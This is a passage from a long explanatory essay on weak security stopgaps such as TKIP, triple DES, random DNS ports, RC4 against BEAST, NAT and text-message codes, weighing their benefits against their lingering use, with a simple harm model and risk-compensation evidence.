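The search took about 11 seconds on a desktop computer. Allowing a third filler word made it succeed every time, in about 3 milliseconds. The chosen data at the front made the packet look like a message to a closed port, so Windows, Linux and Android devices replied with an error message. The reply contained a full, decrypted copy of the packet and went to an address the attacker controlled.

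### From an hour to a minute

These attacks all depended on failure reports, so a network that stopped sending the reports was safe from them. Vanhoef and Piessens (2015), in *All Your Biases Belong to Us*, instead attacked RC4, the cipher that TKIP had inherited. RC4's keystream is not quite random. Its second byte, for example, is zero twice as often as it should be. An attacker who captures many copies of the same packet, each encrypted with a different keystream, can use these biases to estimate which contents are most likely. Vanhoef and Piessens found a way to generate identical packets quickly, ranked the possible contents by likelihood, and used the old checksum to rule out wrong candidates. They recovered the Michael key within an hour.

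One of TKIP's repairs helped attackers. To avoid the weak RC4 keys that had made WEP insecure, TKIP's mixing function sets the first three bytes of every packet's key from the packet counter. The counter is public, so those bytes are too, and earlier research had shown that setting them this way weakens the encryption.

The fastest attack came in 2019. Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef, in *Breaking WPA-TKIP Using Side-Channel Attacks*, found that many products had adopted defences against Beck and Tews's attack. Ubuntu and several other versions of Linux delayed each failure report by a random time of up to a minute, and OpenBSD sent no report after just one failure. But a device can reveal in other ways whether the old checksum was correct. On Linux, for instance, the researchers could tell from its power-saving behaviour. Signals like this let them bypass the defences and recover the Michael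 key in 1 to 4 minutes, down from 7 to 8 minutes for the best earlier attack of this type. Unlike Beck and Tews, they could also target the access point, and so decrypt traffic in both directions.

TKIP thus gave a network a reasonable defence in 2004 but a poor one in 2019. Its effect on harm depends heavily on how many networks still used it by then.

### Counting the networks that kept it

Access points broadcast the types of encryption they support, so surveyors can walk or drive through an area and count how many support each type. Vanhoef and Piessens walked through two Belgian municipalities, Leuven and Heverlee. Schepers and colleagues collected broadcasts in two Boston neighbourhoods, in Hasselt in Belgium and in Leipzig in Germany. Astillo, Sengupta and Vanhoef (2026) surveyed rural hotspots for *Open Challenges for Secure and Scalable Wi-Fi Connectivity in Rural Areas* by driving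 through parts of the Philippines and India with a phone app.

| Survey | Networks counted | Share supporting TKIP |
|---|---|---|
| Vanhoef and Piessens, Belgium, published 2013 | Encrypted networks among 6,803 | 71% |
| Vanhoef, April 2016, as Schepers and colleagues report it | Encrypted networks | 57.52% |
| Schepers and colleagues, three countries, December 2018 | 23,926 encrypted networks | 44.81% |
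| Astillo and colleagues, Philippines, published 2026 | 2,620 networks of all kinds | 19.6% |
| Astillo and colleagues, India, published 2026 | 6,464 networks of all kinds | 13.2% |

These numbers aren't comparable enough to show a trend. In December 2018, the share was 28% in Leipzig and 58% in Hasselt, a larger difference than the whole apparent fall from 2013 to 2018. Astillo and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which the share ranged from 18% to 54% across selected European countries. The two newest figures include unencrypted networks in the total, which lowers the percentage. They also count something slightly different, because the phone app reports the ciphers for traffic to individual devices but not the cipher for messages to the whole network.

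Even so, TKIP support in Belgium went from 71% in Leuven and Heverlee to 58% in Hasselt over about five years, which suggests a slow decline. The low Asian figures could reflect further decline or regional differences. Astillo and colleagues were surprised at how many networks in the Philippines still supported TKIP and suggested that people in rural areas may replace equipment less often.

Two other recent surveys recorded each network's security label but not its cipher. *In Numeris Veritas* (Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,087 networks at industrial sites, using records volunteers had submitted since 2020. It found WPA2 on 73.9%, WEP on 6.3% and WPA on 5.8%. The sample is narrow because the networks were found by searching for names such as "PLC" or "Siemens", and people who reveal that much in a network's name may be careless in other ways. Kaspersky's *Wardriving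 assessment across Mexico* recorded 84,588 signals in three cities ahead of the 2026 World Cup and classed about 82% as secure because they used WPA2 or its successor, WPA3. Neither survey helps much in measuring how many networks still accept TKIP, because a network labelled WPA2 may still accept it.

### How mixed mode kept TKIP alive

A WPA2 access point can run in mixed mode, accepting both TKIP and the AES-based protocol, CCMP. An owner can therefore buy a new access point and keep using an old printer that supports only TKIP.

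Each device in a mixed network has its own key for its own traffic, so a new laptop can use AES while the printer uses TKIP. The access point also sends some messages to every device at once, encrypted with a single group key. All the devices must be able to read these messages, so the access point encrypts them with TKIP, the older cipher, and the laptop must still use TKIP to read them.

Armitage wrote that an access point uses TKIP for group traffic when a TKIP device joins. According to Schepers and colleagues, the choice depends on the access point's settings, and one that offers both ciphers always uses TKIP for group traffic. The surveys fit their account, since they identified the group cipher from access points' routine broadcasts. Group traffic therefore stays on TKIP after an owner replaces the last old device, until someone also changes the setting.

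Most owners had no reason to look for TKIP on their networks. Vanhoef and Piessens thought so many networks supported it because most routers used mixed mode by default when an owner chose WPA2. These owners had followed the standard advice, and their networks worked. Their false assurance was unusual because it came from believing they had stopped using TKIP, rather than from believing TKIP was strong. Dark Reading (2010) reported that even at that year's RSA conference, an event mainly for security professionals, more than 60% of the Wi-Fi equipment was using WEP or TKIP.

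Because of mixed mode, the survey figures also overstate the danger to modern devices. In the 2013 survey, 19% of encrypted networks offered only TKIP, and all their traffic was exposed. Another 52% offered TKIP alongside another protocol. On those networks, a newer device's own traffic was usually safe from the attacks on TKIP, but its group messages were not, and an attacker might still be able to shut down the whole network.

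A performance penalty did more to push people off TKIP than warnings could. 802.11n, a much faster version of Wi-Fi, does not support it, so devices using TKIP could not reach the new speeds. In 2009 the Wi-Fi Alliance also banned combining the two in its 802.11n certification. Owners who switched to AES would notice the extra speed but not the extra security. But access points that merely allowed TKIP did not incur the penalty, and mixed mode was still common years later.

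### A retirement date that moved

The Wi-Fi Alliance began certifying WPA2 products in September 2004 and required WPA2 in new certified products from March 2006. The Alliance's *WPA2 Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Products* (2006) promoted WPA2 as fully compatible with WPA, the stopgap. That compatibility made WPA2 easier to sell, and it meant that people could add WPA2 without removing WPA.

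A plan for removal followed only in 2010, the year after Beck and Tews published. Jisc, which runs the network that connects British universities, described it in an advisory that September:

- From January 2011, new access points could not offer TKIP alone.
- From January 2012, the same rule would cover all new devices.
- From January 2014, new access points could not offer mixed mode, which would in effect end TKIP in new products.

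The advisory also shows that rules had kept TKIP in use. Some universities wanted to turn it off on eduroam, the network that lets visiting students and staff log in with their home accounts, but the British eduroam rules had required many of them to keep supporting WPA. Jisc dropped that requirement only when it announced the plan. Certification had also hindered better defaults. Until the change, the Wi-Fi Alliance required access points to ship with no encryption, which left each buyer to choose between TKIP, mixed mode and AES.

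The 2014 deadline passed without the ban on mixed mode. In March 2015, Wi-Fi Alliance's *Removal of TKIP from Wi-Fi Devices* (2015) told network administrators that WPA "no longer provides sufficient security". Yet manufacturers could still offer mixed mode in the main settings of a certified device, although the Alliance discouraged it, and could offer TKIP alone in a secondary menu. The Alliance recommended that manufacturers remove TKIP altogether once their own research showed that their market no longer needed it. A manufacturer will lose some customers with old devices if it removes TKIP early, but very little if it waits.

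The IEEE was no quicker to retire TKIP. Schepers and colleagues report that in July 2017 its members agreed unanimously that TKIP should at least be deprecated (formally discouraged in the standard), but took no action. In May 2018 they voted to keep both WEP and TKIP in the standard and not to mark TKIP as deprecated yet. Accounts conflict on when the IEEE formally deprecated TKIP, and some give a date before these votes, so the formal date is a poor measure of when TKIP's retirement began.

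Members gave two reasons for the 2018 vote. Products on the market still used TKIP, and the available countermeasures dealt with most of its weaknesses. The first reason is circular, because manufacturers could cite the standard as grounds for continuing to support TKIP. The second held only until 2019, when attacks got past those countermeasures.

### Delay and tail

There is little evidence that TKIP delayed its successor. The Wi-Fi Alliance certified the first WPA2 products less than two years after announcing WPA. That was about a year later than its chairman had forecast, but complicated standards often run late, and none of these sources attributes the delay to TKIP. Ferguson had turned down work on a stronger Michael for the successor's sake. Manufacturers also adopted the successor before they had to, getting almost 600 products certified for WPA2 in the 18 months when it was optional.

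There may have been some delay at the next stage, when the successor existed but was not yet compulsory. Until March 2006, the Wi-Fi Alliance would still certify new products that had TKIP but not AES, which added to the installed base. TKIP was meant for hardware bought before 2003, but by 2006 some of the devices that depended on it were almost new. The Alliance's 2015 advice reflected this by telling administrators to consider ending mixed mode once they had fewer devices from before 2006. An earlier deadline for WPA2 would probably have made TKIP easier to retire later, though it would have raised the price of some products or kept them off the market.

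How long TKIP lingered is clearer than how much harm it caused. Its lingering use had already lasted more than fourteen years when Schepers and colleagues found TKIP on nearly half of the encrypted networks they surveyed, and figures from 2026 put the duration at more than twenty. Attacks became easier during that time, but an attacker generally has to be within radio range, and many of the surveyed networks were in mixed mode. The Wi-Fi Alliance's help page, *What are "legacy protocols"?*, calls the threat of a compromise small.

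To fully answer whether the stopgap reduced harm, we would need to know what Wi-Fi owners would have done without one. Some would have bought new equipment sooner, some would have added separate encryption such as IPSec, and others would have kept WEP. No one knows the proportions, and the surveys don't show how many of the 15 million or more devices in use in 2002 ever received the TKIP update.

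WEP's history suggests that some networks would have kept using outdated encryption even without TKIP. Nobody released WEP as a stopgap or defended it after 2001, yet Vanhoef and Piessens found it on 14% of encrypted networks in 2013, and it was slightly more common than WPA on the industrial networks that Kampourakis and colleagues studied. Without TKIP, manufacturers might have built access points that mixed AES with WEP, which would have been worse. Or they might have refused to mix the two because WEP was so plainly broken, forcing owners to switch fully to AES. TKIP lasted partly because it was good enough to be worth supporting.

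However, TKIP's benefit and its continued use came from partly different decisions. Old devices benefited from a software update that replaced WEP with TKIP. Much of TKIP's later use came from new access points that offered it by default, whether or not the owner had an old device. Manufacturers could have released the same update in 2003 and, a few years later, shipped access points with TKIP switched off unless the owner turned it on. Owners of old hardware would have had one extra setting to change.

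## What happened with other security stopgaps?

TKIP is still in use more than twenty years after its successor arrived. The US standards institute NIST retired another stopgap for government use on a date it had set years ahead, and a third exposed its users to a flaw that nobody could fix.

### Triple DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's cipher in 1977, and the financial industry used it widely. Its 56-bit key allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. By the late 1990s, an attacker could search through them. NIST (1999) described a machine costing $250,000 that had cracked a message in 56 hours. It found the key after trying a quarter of the possibilities, so an average search would take about twice as long. NIST said it could no longer support DES for many uses.

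NIST had started work on AES in January 1997, but people need a long time to gain confidence in a new cipher. Triple DES was used in the meantime. It runs DES three times in sequence with different keys, and the best known attack takes as much work as searching for a 112-bit key. Researchers had studied DES for twenty years, so users did not have to trust an untried design, as they did with Michael, which Ferguson invented for TKIP.

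NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) said that triple DES would give agencies "strong protective measures" until AES was available, "probably in 2001". NIST acknowledged that triple DES was temporary and that AES would be more secure and efficient, but it didn't call triple DES weak. NIST approved AES for government use in November 2001, as it had forecast, and there is no sign that triple DES delayed it.

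The 1999 notice also allowed agencies to keep using single DES, but only in existing systems. If they bought new equipment to support those systems, they were to choose triple DES products where feasible and run them in single-DES mode, so that the equipment would be ready to switch to triple DES. Until 2006, by contrast, the Wi-Fi Alliance certified new products that could not run AES.

NIST set no end date for triple DES. It expected triple DES and AES to coexist during a gradual transition. Its later plan for retiring DES let agencies use triple DES "for the foreseeable future", though NIST encouraged them to choose AES.

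Triple DES had also inherited a weakness that longer keys could not fix. It encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits, while AES uses 128. In a common method called CBC, the sender XORs each message block *m* with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

*c*<sub>i</sub> = *E*(*m*<sub>i</sub> ⊕ *c*<sub>i−1</sub>)

If two encrypted blocks under the same key happen to match, the inputs must have matched as well. An eavesdropper then learns:

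*m*<sub>i</sub> ⊕ *m*<sub>j</sub> = *c*<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ *c*<sub>j−1</sub>

Anyone who knows one of the two message blocks can now read the other. With 64-bit blocks, 2<sup>*d*</sup> encrypted blocks produce about 2<sup>2*d*−65</sup> matches on average, or half a match after 2<sup>32</sup> blocks (about 32 gigabytes). A fast connection can carry that much data in under an hour.

Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *Sweet32*, turned this into a practical attack on websites. They ran code in a browser that repeatedly sent the same secret login cookie to a server, recorded the encrypted traffic, and searched it for matches. In their test, they recovered the cookie from 610 gigabytes of traffic in 30.5 hours. About 87% of the web servers they examined supported triple DES, but only 1–2% of connections used it. Even fewer stayed open long enough for the attack, and they estimated that about 0.6% of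 connections to popular sites were vulnerable.

NIST had known about the underlying problem for years, which is why AES has larger blocks. In 2012 it limited how much data users could encrypt with one set of keys, but still allowed up to 2<sup>32</sup> blocks with three different keys. After the demonstration, NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) announced that this limit would drop to 2<sup>20</sup> blocks. That is about 8 megabytes, and the chance of a match within it is roughly 1 in 34 million. The lower limit also makes triple DES inconvenient for many uses, which gave people another reason to switch.

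Guidance in 2019 set 31 December 2023 as the last day agencies could use triple DES to encrypt new data. NIST (2023) confirmed the deadline and called triple DES an "interim replacement". The deadline came 22 years after the stronger cipher, AES, became a standard. On 1 January 2024, NIST withdrew the triple DES specification, Barker and Mouha's *Recommendation for the Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA) Block Cipher* (2017). Agencies may still decrypt old data.

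Card payments still use triple DES. Kisley, Langford and Bowles (2023), in *Migration to AES Protected Payments*, told an industry meeting that no card brand had publicly set an end date for it and that, without more action, 2031 was "the good case". One obstacle is getting new keys into terminals already in shops. Under the industry's rules, a key is only as strong as the weakest key that has ever encrypted it, so a terminal gains little from an AES key encrypted with triple DES. The speakers said that, until a new standard was approved, someone would have to visit each terminal or send it back to the factory.

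The PCI Security Standards Council's latest standard for payment terminals requires 128-bit strength for the keys that protect the terminal itself, which rules out triple DES for those keys. But Basilio, writing for the security company Foregenix, notes that terminals may still use it for PINs and card data. In September 2026, the payment company Bluefin (2026) still described triple DES as widely used and permitted.

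### RC4 as a cure for BEAST

HTTPS websites encrypt traffic with a protocol called TLS. In 2011 most sites still ran its first version, TLS 1.0, which also used CBC. To start each new message, TLS 1.0 reused the last encrypted block of the previous one, which an eavesdropper had already seen. That September, Duong and Rizzo showed how to exploit this with an attack they named BEAST. It requires code in the victim's browser that can add text to the connection.

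1. The attacker records an encrypted block *c*<sub>i</sub> that contains a secret *m*<sub>i</sub>, such as part of a login cookie, and guesses that the secret is *g*.
2. The attacker notes the latest encrypted block, *z*, which the browser will XOR into whatever it sends next. The attacker makes the browser send *g* ⊕ *c*<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ *z*.
3. The two copies of *z* cancel, so the browser encrypts *g* ⊕ *c*<sub>i−1</sub>.
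4. If the result equals *c*<sub>i</sub>, the guess was right.

The attacker lines up the secret so that only one byte in a block is unknown, and so needs at most 256 guesses for each byte.

TLS 1.1, published in 2006, had already properly fixed the flaw by starting every message with an unpredictable value, but few browsers and sites supported it. Server operators could, however, set their servers to prefer RC4, a cipher that BEAST does not work against because it produces a keystream and has no blocks to chain. Microsoft was among those that suggested this workaround.

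This was the same RC4 that WEP and TKIP used. TLS gives every connection an unrelated key, which prevents the attack that broke WEP, but the biases in the keystream remained. In 2013 AlFardan, Bernstein, Paterson and colleagues showed that an attacker could use them to recover a secret that a browser sent many times. Two years later Vanhoef and Piessens, in the paper that also attacked TKIP, recovered a web cookie in about 75 hours. The Internet Engineering Task Force had already prohibited RC4 in all versions of TLS in February 2015, with RFC 7465.

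Meanwhile, browser makers had learned to block BEAST in software by splitting each message so that the attacker could no longer predict the value mixed into the sensitive part. Sites that had switched to RC4 had therefore given up a repairable method for a permanently flawed cipher. The advice to switch made some sense in the weeks after BEAST appeared, before browsers had the repair. It made much less sense by 2013, but a server's settings stay the same until someone changes them.

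Some servers' settings ranked RC4 first and triple DES second, ahead of AES, so these servers fell back to triple DES when Firefox removed RC4. According to Bhargavan and Leurent, Firefox's use of triple DES peaked at that point. Their scan found that about 1.1% of the 100,000 most popular sites supported AES but still preferred triple DES.

It is unclear whether the switch to RC4 harmed anyone, because the published attacks on it were laboratory demonstrations. But the people who recommended RC4 had considered only one attack when comparing it with CBC, which was too narrow a comparison given RC4's history.

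### Random ports in the DNS

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names like example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. A server called a resolver looks up names for many users and stores the answers for a while. If an attacker gets a false answer into this store, everyone who relies on the resolver may go to the attacker's computer instead of the real site.

Each query contains a 16-bit number, and the resolver accepts only a reply that repeats it. An attacker has to guess the number, one of 65,536, before the real answer arrives. Paul Vixie, a developer of the widely used DNS program BIND, had warned in 1995, under the heading "What We Cannot Fix", that this gave little protection. A post on the NANOG (2008) mailing list for network operators quoted his warning.

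For years, attackers could not exploit the weakness quickly, because after a failed attempt they had to wait until the stored answer expired. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found that they could avoid the wait by asking for one made-up name after another in the same domain. Each name gave them a new chance to get a forged answer in before the real one, and a single success could poison the answer for the whole domain.

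Software makers responded by having resolvers send each query from a randomly chosen port. The reply has to come back to the same port, so the attacker must guess that number as well. Suppose an attacker can send 100 forged replies in each race and run ten races a second. The attacker has an even chance of success after about 45 seconds if the port is known, but only after almost five weeks if the resolver picks from about 64,000 ports. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, described the change as the consensus among makers of DNS software.

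Vixie accepted it without enthusiasm. He wrote on another mailing list that he hated the trade-off, but that the stopgap worked and "we had nothing else ready to roll out". Hubert (2008), who represented the rival program PowerDNS, answered in *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* that users would no longer fall victim within seconds and that performance would drop only slightly. Slides by Clegg (2008), an engineer at the company behind BIND, listed BIND and products from Microsoft and Cisco as vulnerable, and PowerDNS, djbdns and Unbound as safe. The stopgap had therefore been practical for some time, but BIND's users had gone without it.

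Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *DNS Resilience against Forged Answers*, wrote the measure into an internet standard. They offered it for the "interim period" before anyone could secure the DNS more fully. They also saw a reason to keep it afterwards, since even a resolver that can verify answers cryptographically saves work by discarding obvious forgeries first.

The successor was DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS answers that resolvers can check. Its specification dates from 2005, but the root of the DNS, where the chain of signatures starts, was still unsigned in 2008. Bortzmeyer (2009), in *RFC 5452*, doubted that enough people would ever deploy DNSSEC for it to provide real protection. He has been right so far, as Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, put its adoption below 10%. They attribute this partly to a collective action problem. Signing a domain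 achieves little while few resolvers check signatures, and resolvers have little to check while few domains are signed.

Random ports may have made DNSSEC seem less urgent, but adoption was already slow before 2008 and would probably have stayed slow without them. Meanwhile, the stopgap prevented an attack that took seconds, and each operator could install the update without waiting for anyone else.

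### Address translation

Network address translation (NAT), a different stopgap, interfered with random ports. NAT lets many devices share one public internet address by having the router rewrite the address and port on each outgoing packet. Some routers assigned the new ports in a predictable order, which undid the resolver's random choice. JVN (2008), a Japanese vulnerability database, carried a warning about this within weeks of the DNS update.

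Network address translation (NAT) was not a security measure, but it is a useful comparison because its designers were candid about its limits. In 1994, when the internet was running short of addresses, Egevang and Francis proposed NAT in RFC 1631 as a short-term solution. They said its drawbacks made it inappropriate for the long term and perhaps even for the short term. The long-term solution became IPv6, a version of the internet protocol with far more addresses, which engineers standardised in 1998. According to Bucknall and colleagues, IPv6 still serves only about half of internet users.

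NAT is stronger evidence that a stopgap can delay its replacement than TKIP or triple DES. IPv6 is not compatible with IPv4, so early adopters paid to install it and still had to run IPv4. NAT let everyone else postpone that expense by easing the address shortage that was supposed to drive the move to IPv6. Without NAT, IPv6 would probably have spread sooner, but far fewer devices could have gone online in the meantime.

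### Codes by text message

Many websites text the account owner a code when someone logs in, so a stolen password is not enough to get into the account. A thief can still trick the owner into revealing the code or persuade a phone company to transfer the owner's number. Text codes are therefore weaker than a security key, a small device that proves its owner's identity only to the genuine website.

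For this stopgap, unlike the others, there are measurements of how many real attacks it stopped. Google worked with researchers at New York University and the University of California, San Diego, to study attempts to take over Google accounts. *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) reports these results:

| Kind of attack | Stopped by a text-message code | Stopped by a prompt on the user's phone | Stopped by a security key |
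|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, using stolen passwords | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bulk phishing | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Targeted at one person | 76% | 90% | 100% |

Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or codes. Text-message codes cut successful bulk phishing by 96%, but successful targeted attacks by only about 75%. Google estimated that one user in a million faced targeted attacks. The codes made most people much safer than a password alone did, but they gave much less protection to journalists or politicians who faced targeted attacks.

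These figures bear on Willison's objection to partial defences. An attacker trying millions of stolen passwords usually moves on when one account is blocked, so stopping 96% of bulk attempts protects most people, but an attacker targeting a particular person will try again. The results also depend on how attackers behaved at the time. Google showed these challenges only when a login looked suspicious, and criminals have more reason to learn how to steal text-message codes when every site uses them.

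Companies did not generally introduce the codes as a stopgap, but NIST later gave them something close to that status. In 2016 it proposed to phase them out of its guidelines for government logins. The final 2017 version instead classed them as "restricted", and the 2025 revision kept that class. An agency may use a restricted method if it accepts the risk, tells users about the weakness, and offers them an unrestricted alternative. It must also have a plan for moving away from the method, though NIST set no end date.

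### What ends weak practice

Few of these measures ended because users noticed a weakness and switched. Usually someone else had to set an end date, change a default or make the alternative cheaper.

A single cutoff date works best when one organisation controls the whole network. Bucknall and colleagues describe how ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, permanently disabled its original protocol on 1 January 1983, leaving only TCP/IP. ARPANET was small and had one owner, whereas Wi-Fi networks had millions of owners, so nobody could have switched off TKIP on all of them.

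The payment-card industry comes closer to having such control, because shops that want to take cards must follow its security rules. In October 2008, the PCI Security Standards Council ruled that shops could not install new systems that used WEP after March 2009 and had to stop using existing ones by the end of June 2010. Stopping new installations first kept the problem from growing while shops replaced their existing systems. The rules did not apply to networks outside the payment business, where WEP was still easy to find in 2013.

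The council had more trouble with SSL, the predecessor of TLS, and the early versions of TLS. In April 2015 it gave the industry until June 2016 to abandon them. That December it moved the deadline to June 2018, after companies reported that the change was technically simple but caused problems for their businesses. Some payment terminals could keep using the old protocols even after that if their operators showed that known attacks did not work on the terminals. The extension allowed weak connections for two more years, but the council kept to the new deadline.

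Its AES requirement fared worse. Companies were supposed to support AES for PINs by January 2023, but Kisley and colleagues report that the council suspended the date in 2021. In their informal poll of several countries, respondents from Canada and the Benelux countries said progress depended on the card schemes. Australia, where an industry body had government backing, planned to introduce AES from 2026 and retire triple DES by about 2030. The speakers concluded that the change needed mandates. They suggested requiring AES in new and repaired devices immediately, then in another quarter of all devices each year, reaching 100% in the fourth year. They also pointed to liability as a source of pressure. In September 1998, a German court called DES out of date for bank cards and ordered a bank to repay a customer's stolen money.

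The web moved slowly from unencrypted HTTP to HTTPS, without a single authority to direct the change. The technology was ready by 2000, but for years few sites used it except for payments, where card rules required it. Site owners had to buy a certificate, a file that proves a site's identity, and the setup was hard even for experts. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS common: a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates free and easier to obtain, browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on all federal websites by the end of 2016.

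These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but they solved different problems. Free certificates removed a cost, which helped small sites that no mandate covered. Browser warnings gave site owners a reason to act by showing visitors a weakness that had been invisible. Warnings would have been harder to justify before certificates were free, since they would have penalized small sites for not paying. Windows did not introduce a similar warning for Wi-Fi networks secured with WEP or TKIP until 2019, even though owners of newer equipment could already switch to AES for free.

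Changing a default can also cut off people who depend on the old method, so it helps to find them first. Microsoft did this before restricting another use of RC4, in Kerberos, the login system of Windows networks. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* explains that the January 2026 update recorded requests that needed RC4 so that administrators could find them. *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) announced that the July update removed this trial mode and restricted RC4 for everyone. Administrators had only six months to prepare, but they had a list of what might break.

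### The cases compared

| Stopgap | Was the successor known? | Benefit | Delay to successor | Tail | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TKIP | Yes | Much harder to attack than WEP; break-ins prevented unknown | Little evidence | More than 20 years | Still in use |
| Triple DES | AES was in development | Made searching for the key impractical; incidents prevented unknown | None apparent | 22 years in US government | NIST's deadline; still in use in payments |
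| Random DNS ports | Yes, but few used it | About 64,000 times more guesses, by calculation | Possible | Still needed | DNSSEC remains rare |
| RC4 against BEAST | Yes, TLS 1.1 | Blocked BEAST, but exposed users to other attacks | Unclear | A few years | RFC 7465 and browser makers |
| Text-message codes | Security keys and phone prompts came later | Stopped 100% of automated, 96% of bulk and 76% of targeted attacks | Unclear | Still in use | NIST restricts them |
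| Address translation | Only as competing proposals | Let many devices share an address | Probable | Since 1998 | IPv6 serves about half of users |

The table can't show how often stopgaps succeed, because its cases were chosen for their different outcomes. Some kinds of stopgap are also more likely to be remembered. One that lasts for decades attracts surveys and new attacks, which leave a long record, while one that its successor replaces after a year leaves very little. Successful stopgaps may therefore be more common than the table suggests. Failures can also go unrecorded, especially inside companies that never publish what went wrong.

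Stopgaps that nobody released are the hardest cases to find, because when engineers decide to wait for something better, people usually blame the old system for the harm in the meantime. DNS is an exception. Some DNS programs used random ports before 2008 and others did not, so the harm from waiting became visible once Kaminsky found his attack.

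## When is it justified to release a protection known to be weak?

Vixie accepted random DNS ports in 2008 because nothing better was ready, and TKIP's designers gave much the same reason. That reason is not enough by itself, because a stopgap that causes enough false assurance or entrenchment leaves users worse off than waiting would have.

### A rule for release

The rule below shows how large the effects would have to be. It is an original illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the security literature. It needs six quantities:

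- *h* is the harm per month without any protection.
- *e* is the share of that harm that the stopgap removes.
- *r* is the extra exposure from false assurance, so 0.2 means 20% more.
- *s* is the share of the harm that the successor removes.
- *T* is the number of months until the successor would arrive if nobody released a stopgap.
- *D* is the number of months by which the stopgap delays the successor.

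After a release, users suffer harm of (1 + *r*)(1 − *e*)*h* a month until the successor arrives, which takes *T* + *D* months. If the makers wait instead, users suffer *h* a month for *T* months. They then have the successor for the *D* months in which they would otherwise still have the stopgap, and suffer (1 − *s*)*h* a month. Every term contains *h*, so it cancels. Release reduces harm if:

(1 + *r*)(1 − *e*)(*T* + *D*) < *T* + (1 − *s*)*D*

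Suppose the successor is 24 months away and will remove 95% of the harm. The stopgap removes 60%, but users expose themselves to 20% more risk, so monthly harm with the stopgap is 1.2 × 0.4, or 0.48 of the unprotected level. If the stopgap doesn't delay the successor, it reduces total harm over those 24 months to the equivalent of 11.52 unprotected months, a gain of 12.48. Each month of delay adds 0.43 to the harm, because users suffer 0.48 instead of the 0.05 that the successor would have left. This stopgap could therefore delay its successor by about 29 months, more than doubling the wait, before it did net harm.

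Suppose the stopgap removes only 30% of the harm and exposure grows by 50%. Monthly harm becomes 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05 times the unprotected level. Users are worse off from the first month, and any delay in the stronger safeguard adds to the loss.

It is easy to overestimate *e*. The figure has to cover everyone at risk, including people who never switch the protection on. A check that stops 90% of attacks but runs on half of all devices has an *e* of 45%. Ferguson made this kind of argument about administrators, since a stronger but slower check could have protected fewer people overall. The figure also has to account for attackers who try again. Suppose a filter has a 60% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, and an attacker who would always succeed without it tries five times. The attacker gets through at least once 92% of the time, so *e* against that attacker is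 only about 8%.

### Late users and adapting attackers

The rule covers only the period before the successor arrives, but TKIP's history shows that a stopgap can do harm long afterwards. In the first example, suppose 45% of users keep the stopgap for another 60 months when they would otherwise have moved to the successor. That adds 0.45 × 60 × 0.43, or 11.61 months of unprotected harm, and cancels almost all of the original gain.

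If the people still using a stopgap would otherwise have had no protection, this tail of users is a benefit of 14.04. A survey that only counts them therefore cannot show whether the tail is harmful. Someone with a new laptop and a router that offered TKIP by default would otherwise have used AES, while someone with an old printer may otherwise have used WEP.

Attackers also learn to get around the stopgap. If its *e* falls steadily from 60% to zero over the 24 months, it averages 30%, and the gain drops from 12.48 to 3.84. After about 17 months, the stopgap removes less harm than the extra exposure adds, so users would be better off without it, provided they also stopped taking the extra risk.

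| Case, with no delay to the successor | Gain, in months of unprotected harm |
|---|---|
| *e* stays at 60%, no tail | 12.48 |
| *e* stays at 60%, and late users would otherwise have the successor | 0.87 |
| *e* stays at 60%, and late users would otherwise have nothing | 26.52 |
| *e* falls to zero, no tail | 3.84 |
| *e* falls to zero, and late users would otherwise have the successor | −27.21 |
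| *e* falls to zero, and late users would otherwise have nothing | −1.56 |

The last two rows show what happens if late users keep taking 20% more risk after the protection stops working. A long tail then harms even people who had no alternative, though it harms them much less.

False assurance can also make a weak protection lose effectiveness faster. *Risk compensation after HIV-1 vaccination may accelerate viral adaptation and reduce cost-effectiveness* models a vaccine with 60% efficacy that fails against some strains of the virus. In the model, the resistant strains grow from 17% of the virus in circulation to about 45% over 15 years, or to about 55% if vaccinated people also take more risks. Computer attackers adapt deliberately rather than by mutation, and they have more reason to defeat a protection when more people rely on it.

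### Do people take more risks?

Researchers call the behaviour behind *r* risk compensation. Without a delay or a tail, the break-even point for false assurance is still a 1/(1 − *e*)-fold rise in exposure. *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation* (Ioannidis, 2021) gives the same threshold for vaccines where infection is rare. A 2.5-fold rise in exposure cancels the benefit of a vaccine with 60% efficacy. At 20% efficacy, a 1.25-fold rise is enough, while at 95% it takes a rise of about 20-fold.

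His model also shows when extra exposure matters less. With *A* as the probability of infection without a vaccine, *E* as the vaccine's efficacy and *X* as the growth in exposure, the vaccine stops helping the vaccinated person when:

(1 − *E*)(1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>*X*</sup>) = *A*

If *A* is 30% and *E* is 60%, this takes a 3.9-fold rise instead of a 2.5-fold one, because many of the people taking extra risks would have caught the virus anyway. The same applies to a security loss that can happen only once, such as the publication of a secret. A bank account that thieves can empty repeatedly follows the simple rule more closely.

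The evidence on whether people behave this way is contested. In *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security*, Renaud and Warkentin (2017) trace the idea to Peltzman, who noticed that seat-belt laws had not reduced road deaths as much as expected. Wilde later proposed that each person has a target level of risk and takes more risks whenever safety measures push their actual risk below it. Some critics put this theory on a par with belief in a flat earth. One traffic study found that drivers with seat belts followed other cars more closely, but two others found no increase in risky driving.

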